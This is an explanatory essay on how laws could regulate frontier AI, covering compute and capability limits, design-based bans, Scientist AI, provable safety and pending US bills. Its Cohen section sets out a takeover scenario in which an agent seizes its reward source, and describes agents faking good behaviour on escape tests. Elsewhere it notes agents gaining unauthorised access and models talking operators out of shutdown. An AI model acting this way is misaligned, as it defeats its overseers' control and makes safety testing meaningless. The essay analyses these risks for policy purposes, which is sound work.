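But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The two models are clearly different in use, and a regulator relying on loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

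Kaplan also objects, in oaoage's summary, that a company could shift its loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A regulator could fix this by keeping a secret test set, but it would still have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

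### How a capability index works

The remaining option is to measure what the finished model can do. A single test works poorly for this because leading models soon get nearly everything right, so the test stops distinguishing between them. An index combines many tests of different difficulty.

Ho and colleagues built theirs from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

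score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the real scores.

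With enough overlap between tests, the method can compare models that never took the same test. If GPT-4 took tests A and B and a newer model took B and C, their results on B link tests A and C. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index based on capability tests would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, distillation and better data without anyone having to measure them separately. But regulators could calculate it only after a model existed, so they would lose the early warning that compute provides. The result also depends on how long testers let the model reason and which tools they give it.

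A legal limit would need more precision than the current indices have. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 157, so nobody could say with confidence whether it exceeded a limit of 153. Different versions of an index can also give the same model different scores. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in Epoch AI's table and 149 in the Anthropic table that oaoage reproduces, so whether it exceeded a limit of 148 would depend on which table the law used.

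A more basic problem is that a single capability score can miss a dangerous model. The tests behind Ho and colleagues' index mostly cover areas such as mathematics and reasoning, so a specialised model that designed pathogens could do badly on all of them and get a low score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability has more than one dimension, noting that Claude models did better at coding and worse at one visual test than their overall scores predicted. Some of the abilities that matter most are also becoming harder to test at all. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this of the abilities that models use in AI research.

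### Does it matter that the units are unequal?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way Celsius does, where a ten-degree rise is the same increase in temperature from 20 as from 30. A rise from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

Lewis traces the problem to the S-shaped curve. The researchers chose it by convention, and other curves would fit the scores about as well but change the gaps between models. If each test could have its own curve shape, the scores would show only which models were better, not by how much. People also design new tests to distinguish between the latest models, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect the choice of tests. Lewis compares the index to IQ, which has similar limitations.

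This objection matters less for a fixed limit than for other uses of an index. A rule that bans everything above 160 only needs the index to rank models correctly, and Lewis accepts that test scores usually rank them roughly correctly. The objection is much more serious for a rule that lets companies improve their models by five points a year, because five points might be a trivial change at one level and a dangerous one at another. The sixfold estimate of efficiency has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues measured the effect of extra compute on Llama models and applied it to stronger ones, which works only if a unit means the same thing for both.

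A law could use a compute limit to decide which models officials test, and the test results to decide which models to ban. McCandlish wants regulation to consider training compute, actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. If the limit were 10<sup>25</sup> operations, officials would inspect a harmless weather model above it instead of banning it, and they could start before training finished. They would still need another way to find dangerous models below the limit, such as requiring developers to report any model distilled from one above it.

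## Can the law permit AI that is safe by design?

A law could also sort AI systems by how developers build them. A weather model could use as much compute as it needed, because it only forecasts the weather, while a smaller system that made and carried out its own long-term plans might be illegal. Supporters hope this would give developers a legal way to build very capable AI, which most of the proposed bans do not offer.

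### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a detailed proposal of this kind. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of these is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold is expert at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does only that and takes no actions. A personal assistant might be general and autonomous but too limited to do much damage.

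The essay's technical supplement, Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, defines each property:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
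- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks.

The number of strong properties determines the legal tier.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
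| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
| RT-4 | Over 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

*Aguirre's proposed tiers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.*

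Aguirre's essay calls for closing "the gates" to AGI, but its tiers ban outright only systems above the compute limits, which countries could later agree to raise. An AGI below the limits could get a licence if its developer could guarantee that it was safe and controllable and that its off switch could not be removed. Nobody can currently guarantee this, so RT-3 bans such systems until a developer can. It would probably cover the leading models of late 2026, which work alone for long periods and match experts in many fields. Aguirre's scheme would therefore have the same effect on today's AI as the Sanders–Casar list of traits, but unlike the list, it would allow a system whose developer could give the guarantee.

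The lower tiers classify some systems oddly. Aguirre classifies MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, as both general and intelligent, so its developer would have to register it and pay for independent audits before releasing it. But a narrow system with expert knowledge of viruses would be in RT-1 if it took no actions, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre says in a footnote that such a system should probably be in a higher tier.

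His compute limits address two weaknesses of simpler limits. They count the compute used to train a strong model towards the total for any low-compute model trained on its answers, and they restrict how fast a system may run. The speed limit is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips, so it would also restrict very large groups of agents.

Aguirre expects a licensing system to take years, so he would start with liability. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes strict liability for systems with all three properties, so a company would pay for harm its system caused even if the company had been careful. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved auditor that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe for some other reason. Executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases, and judges could order a company to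 stop. Tegmark's question about who gets paid after an extinction applies here too, and Aguirre accepts that liability alone is the wrong tool for such risks.

### Banning long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, makes the simpler proposal that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. In a September 2024 interview with the lead author, Michael Cohen, Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy summarised the paper's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period.

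Their concern comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a company gives an agent points for good work and can stop giving them. A sufficiently capable agent may work out that it would get the most points by taking control of whatever awards them. People could still switch the agent off or take back control, so it would have a reason to get rid of them, even if nobody had made it hostile. The argument assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it can experiment with its source of reward at little loss, and that a takeover is possible.

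Cohen and his co-authors think testing cannot rule this out. To find out whether an agent would escape if it could, testers have to give it either a real opportunity, which it might take, or a fake one. An agent that recognises the fake has reason to behave well until its release, so passing would not show whether an agent is safe or deceptive. Cohen added that fake opportunities could fool agents for years and produce hundreds of reassuring papers, none of which would apply to the first agent that recognised the fake.

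The argument does not establish that every long-term planner is dangerous. Cohen said that some possible planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", though he added that nobody knows how to build them. He accepts that the ban would stop some safe systems, and he would relax it once researchers could tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because an excellent imitation of a person's behaviour is about as capable as that person. He has also designed an agent that doesn't plan far ahead. It works with one person in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it gets before the door opens. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside. But Cohen acknowledged that a company would find such an agent inconvenient, because it could not deal with the economy in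 real time.

In 2024, Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, so a leading model would now be unlikely to qualify for the exemption for imitators.

The ban also needs a test of capability. A program that schedules a shipping company's fleet for the next year plans over a long period, but it is not capable of overthrowing anyone. It stays legal only because the ban is limited to "sufficiently capable" agents, which Cohen would identify using a list of dangerous abilities and estimates of the compute needed to produce them. A rule about design therefore still relies on older proxies such as compute, though it narrows the range of systems they restrict.

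### Scientist AI

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a design that is supposed to be highly intelligent without having goals. The core of this "Scientist AI" is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

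An ordinary language model learns to continue human text and may acquire human aims in the process. LawZero would instead label most text as a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company saying its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to infer whether it was true.

LawZero would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that their own team will lose, then makes the prediction come true by throwing the match. Developers would avoid this by scoring the Predictor against a fixed set of data that its answers cannot affect, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance.

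A separate program decides whether to release each answer. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of harm after releasing the answer, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is its estimate after withholding it, the program withholds the answer when

log(*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) − log(*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) ≥ *α*,

where *α* is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose someone asks whether a recipe would make at least five grams of a deadly toxin. In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the left-hand side would be about 3.7. Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by more than 40, so the program would withhold it.

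### How strong is the 2026 safety result?

In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the release program in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level. Their theorem is

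chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, they imagine sorting randomly initialised Predictors into groups with about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

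Once *C* exists, the theorem takes only a few lines to prove, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are both small. Bengio and his co-authors expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, and *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

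The theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent, and they probably would not be. One false belief, such as that messages written in a warm tone are harmless, could cause thousands of mistakes at once. The example therefore gives little idea of how large *R* is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally established that *R* is small for a specific danger, and that experiments could refute this but not confirm it.

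The result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It measures risk by what the training data would lead an ideal reasoner to expect, so a danger that the data gave no sign of would not count. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as an architectural bet, which is about right. LawZero has specified how text should be labelled but has not published a finished method for labelling it. It had raised about $35 million when Bengio spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, and training a full-scale version from scratch would be expensive.

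A regulator could still require developers to hand over their training code, then check that no reward depended on the consequences of an answer. It would need the code because, according to Bengio and his co-authors, this property is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

LawZero expects the Predictor's first use to be supervising other companies' AI agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems showing that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent. On this objection, a filter as capable as the agent would make the agent unnecessary. A filter that misses some harmful requests may still be useful alongside other safeguards, but a law should not treat an agent as safe just because it has a filter.

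### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark proposed a stricter standard called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

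Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose a patient's insulin dose every minute. The specification is that the pump must never deliver more than 10 units in any 60 minutes. A short program between the AI and the pump enforces this limit. Before each dose, it adds up what the pump delivered in the previous 59 minutes. If that total is *S* and the AI chooses *a* units, the program delivers the smaller of *a* and 10 − *S*, or nothing if *a* is negative. If the pump has delivered 8.5 units in those 59 minutes and the AI chooses 4, the patient gets 1.5.

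In any 60-minute period, the last dose is at most 10 − *S* and the earlier doses add up to *S*, so the total is at most 10. This proof doesn't depend on how the AI chose *a*, so it would hold even for a superintelligence that wanted to kill the patient, as long as it could affect the patient only by requesting doses.

That condition belongs to the world model, which also assumes that the valve works, that the clock is right and that nobody gives the patient a separate injection. If the valve sticks, the proof is still valid but the patient gets too much insulin. Ten units may also be far too much for a small child. The hospital could choose a better specification, such as keeping blood sugar above a safe level, but proving it would take a model of how this patient responds to meals, exercise and illness.

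Now suppose the AI also talks to the patient, and the hospital wants proof that it never manipulates them. Nobody knows how to write this as a formula. The formula would have to allow the AI to persuade a reluctant patient to take insulin they need, but forbid the AI from frightening them into buying a more expensive pump. The difference depends on what is true, what the patient already believes and what they would want if they understood the situation.

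Most of the harms people fear from advanced AI are more like manipulation than an overdose. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe, while conventional software would check the proofs. The AI would discuss users' needs with them, which might help them write better specifications. But its proofs would still depend on a model of the world.

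### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Some people think that mathematics rules out any proof of AI safety. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

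Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to superintelligence in a paper first circulated in 2016. A perfect harm checker could determine whether any given program would ever harm people. For any ordinary program *T*, one could write a new program that runs *T* and then does something harmful if *T* finishes. The new program causes harm only if *T* stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

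Both results are correct, but they concern a single method that works for *every* program. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the pump example shows. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaved as its specification required. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, far more than the pump program.

A regulator can also avoid the problem by refusing any system submitted without a proof of safety. Developers would have to find the proofs, and checking one is a mechanical task that always finishes. This policy would ban some safe systems because nobody had managed to prove them safe, so it suits lawmakers who consider permitting an unsafe system much worse than banning a safe one.

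The theorems do matter for general-purpose agents. If an agent will run any program a user gives it, predicting everything the agent might do is as hard as predicting what any program might do. Developers would instead need to prove something about the agent's surroundings, for example that no program it runs can reach the internet.

### Is specification now the harder problem?

Writing large proofs used to take so much skilled work that few companies considered it. AI systems can now do much of that work, in languages that let a computer check every step.

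Mathematicians usually start with a precise statement of what they want to prove, but no such statement exists for "this system will not escape human control". Without one, even an AI that can prove almost anything is little help. It may also prove that a system meets a badly written specification that permits the disaster people were worried about.

Even a precisely specified statement can be proved only if it is true, and many desirable statements about large neural networks may be false. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one strange request in a trillion, nobody can prove that it never does so. Making proofs easier to produce also won't improve the world model, which depends on evidence about people, machines and institutions.

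Proofs that are easy to produce should help most with the ordinary software around an AI system. A law could require developers to prove that an agent's network connections are limited to an approved list, or that its chips stop within a second of receiving a shutdown command. Engineers can specify both requirements. The shutdown proof would show that the off switch works, but it wouldn't rule out the AI talking its operators out of using it.

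With Scientist AI, designers instead describe the harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor considers several possible meanings when it estimates the risk. This makes manipulation and loss of control much easier to include, but the designers get a probability from a neural network rather than a proof. They also still have to choose the right harm to describe. Bengio and his co-authors admit that a description that holds up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims.

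### What happens when someone wraps a tool in a program?

A common objection to all these designs is that anyone can turn a passive tool into an agent. For example, a program could list 1,000 things a company might do tomorrow, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to double the company's sales by June, carry out the one with the best odds, and repeat the process the next day. The Predictor still only answers questions, but the combined system pursues a goal for months, which is roughly what Cohen and his co-authors want to ban.

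This happened to GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023, when a programmer put it in a loop called Auto-GPT that gave it tasks and fed back the results. Auto-GPT did not work very well, but a better model would have been more useful in the same loop. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding tools and structure around a model could give it dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and become dangerous later without any change to its weights.

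Aguirre's definition of autonomy partly covers this, because it includes systems that someone could "easily" make autonomous. But if a simple loop is enough, almost every general, intelligent model counts as autonomous. The exemption for passive systems would then cover very little, and developers would lose the main incentive to build them. Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a system *without* strong autonomy. That was reasonable if he was judging how well it worked in a loop, but under that test a regulator would have to keep reassessing old models as people wrote better loops.

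Bengio and his co-authors concede that their result does not stop people from using the Predictor in an agent, and LawZero plans to build agents around it eventually. They reply that the agent's goals would be in the surrounding program, where an inspector could read them, and that the Predictor would check each action for likely harm. That is an advantage over a model whose aims nobody can find in its weights. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on an online forum, predicts that the design would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

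The reply also depends on who controls the Predictor. A company that kept the weights private could refuse suspicious series of questions and require every customer to use the safeguards. If it published the weights, anyone could write a new loop without the safeguards. A law that permitted Scientist AI would therefore have to regulate access to it as well as its design.

Legislators could also regulate the combined system directly. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. A regulator might, for example, let an agent take 20 steps without approval but not 20,000. The rule would apply to the loop, so people could keep using the same model to answer questions.

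LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning what a system can act on. Affordances are the easiest to inspect, because people normally grant them. An official who knows nothing about a system's aims can still check whether it has a bank account, an internet connection or permission to run code. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using access that nobody had given them, so a list of granted permissions is reliable only if the system cannot get more for itself.

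## How safe is safe enough, and who must prove it?

Limits on harm, abilities, computing power or design all require legislators to draw the line for systems that nobody has built yet. Under an approval requirement, the legislature instead appoints a regulator to judge each model on the evidence. The law still has to specify which models need approval, how much risk is acceptable, and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

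### Who loses when the evidence is unclear?

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into company networks, but they can't tell whether it would ever try to escape its developer's control. Whether the developer can release the model on this evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that has to prove the model safe can't release it, but it can if the government has to prove the model dangerous.

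Who bears the burden of proof can greatly affect which models are banned. In an invented example, 90 of 100 new models are safe and ten are dangerous. Tests clearly show that 40 are safe and five are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 55, of which 50 are safe and five are dangerous. If developers must prove that their models are safe, the regulator bans all 55, including the 50 safe ones, and permits no dangerous models. If the government must prove that models are dangerous, the regulator permits all 55, including the five dangerous ones, and bans no safe models. Only better tests could reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

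The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A developer that must prove its model is safe before selling it loses money while the model's safety is unknown, so it has a reason to pay for research. If the developer can sell the model until officials prove it dangerous, it may prefer not to find out whether it is.

A law also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator does not answer. In the United States, large companies planning a merger notify the government and may usually complete the deal after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or go to court. Under most licensing laws, however, silence counts as refusal, so an understaffed agency can keep a product off the market just by falling behind.

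### The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE bills

Members of Congress put forward three major schemes for approving or blocking AI systems in late 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Congress has passed none of them, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

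| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced models | Frontier models (over 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the July version) | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally |
| Standard | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | No binding federal safety standard | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who checks | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
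| Who can stop a model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays unreleased | Release can go ahead | Release can probably go ahead if the model meets any standards in force |

*The last row follows from whether officials must approve a model or may only block it.*

MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer most clearly, since Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. But if the new regulator opened late or had too few experts, MONITOR would in effect pause the release of advanced AI, even if Congress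 had not intended that.

FRONTIER leaves more to the verifiers. The July version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, set duties by size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to publish reports and disclose incidents. Developers that had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years also needed a published safety framework and an annual audit. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, specified that the operation count included later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even so, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall below the threshold, according to figures that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December.

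The July version did not prescribe how safe the largest developers' models had to be. Licensed verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework, if followed properly, was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. King defends this arrangement in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, arguing that capabilities and good practice change faster than a statute can. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the law, but a weaker reason to leave out the acceptable level of risk, which doesn't become obsolete when training methods improve. If the law doesn't set that level, two verifiers could apply very different standards to the same framework, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

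The July text also defined "imminent catastrophic risk", which would justify emergency action, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That definition does not specify how likely the catastrophe must be, so an official with evidence of a 2% chance that a model would escape could not tell whether the danger counted as impending.

FRONTIER leaves many of its most important rules to the regulator, including the minimum contents of safety frameworks and the conditions for licensing verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text created the regulator's post in a single line of the definitions. If nobody wrote the licensing rules, there would be no licensed verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations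 and that the bill would override state safeguards. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

SAFE is the strictest of the three in most respects. Its evaluators would test models before release and before a company used them internally, including for its own research. It would also let federal officials limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Arguing for the bill in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy puts the burden on developers, who "ought to be able to show they’ve done their homework".

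But most of SAFE would not apply until 18 months after it passed. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the law passes would need about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> by then. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model. Jacobs described that power as one for "serious and immediate danger", which puts the burden of proof back on the government.

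All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, so its independence matters. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that staff at the department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally answering to a White House office. A president who could influence approvals could let a favoured company release a dangerous model or keep a rival's safe one off the market. Independent verifiers reduce that risk, but if developers pay them, they have an incentive to please the developers.

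### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed federal testing a year earlier. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

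Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as keeping a system off the market until it met safety criteria, but the prohibition is narrower. It forbids a developer to deploy an advanced system without taking part in the programme and giving the department what it asks for, such as code or weights. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model despite alarming results without breaking that rule.

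The bill is therefore mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards and licensing. According to Congress.wiki, the plan would have to include the test results on scheming, self-replication and automated AI development. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomed the bill and noted that it would let officials consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

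In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators said that none of the AI bills before them, including this one, were advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic proposed in 2026 that the US government should have the power to block dangerous models. A draft bill it was circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October, would make that power difficult to use. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. If the department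 did nothing, or lost, the developer could release the model.

The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing required the judge to consider the harm to the public from *not* blocking it. The department would presumably raise that harm anyway, but a judge following a statutory list of factors may give less weight to one that isn't on it.

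*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected several other criticisms of the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent, but he credited it with good rules on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated research.

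Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because the Commerce Department effectively banned one of its models in June without a published standard or a hearing. But courts can protect companies from arbitrary decisions without leaving a dangerous model on sale during a long case. A law could let officials halt a release immediately for, say, 30 days, and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. The developer of a safe model would then lose a month at most if the government had no good evidence.

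### Numerical risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

Whoever decides whether a model is safe enough needs a standard, such as "unreasonable risk" in California's vetoed SB 1047. Two officials could agree that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether that risk was unreasonable. A numerical limit would settle the question only if someone could estimate the risk.

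Nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant face from all other accidents. Engineers usually work with a more practical target of less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to each reactor's core.

To estimate that chance, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core and calculate the probability of each. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is

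1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/50,000.

That is well below the target. But if a flood disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the true risk is at least 50 times higher. A shared cause of this kind led to the Fukushima disaster in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant's backup power equipment.

Severe accidents have been more frequent than the American target of one in 10,000 reactor-years. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair to the American target because it includes old designs and reactors built under other countries' rules, but it shows that calculated risk can fall within a limit even when the industry's actual accident rate does not.

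In aviation, a failure that would destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which US regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on past accidents. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

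Aircraft manufacturers have to estimate the chance of catastrophic failures, so Ball was only partly right that aviation regulators check facts about parts and never ask whether a plane will crash. But regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. Instead, they require stricter design, review and testing of the software whose failure would be most dangerous. AI models are more like software than generators in this respect, and they are harder to review because nobody wrote their behaviour line by line.

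### Copying the limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that a limit on risk directly expresses what society cares about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base each release decision on. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability limits, then relying mainly on the capability limits.

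For example, a regulator might decide that a model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of an engineered pandemic. Suppose ten groups a year would try to start one, and each would have a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI. The model could then multiply each group's chances by up to 11 before it exceeded the limit. Testers could give novices laboratory tasks with and without the model and see how much it helped.

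The result depends heavily on the guesses. If 100 groups would try instead of ten, a model that only doubled their chances would reach the limit. Still, others could correct this estimate, unlike a vague word such as "unreasonable", because the regulator would have to state its assumptions. An intelligence agency could correct the number of groups, and a biologist could dispute the odds.

A limit on the risk from each model can also allow a large total risk. If companies released 50 models a year, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about one in 200 each year and almost 10% over 20 years. To keep the total risk from rising, a regulator would have to tighten the limit as the number of models grew.

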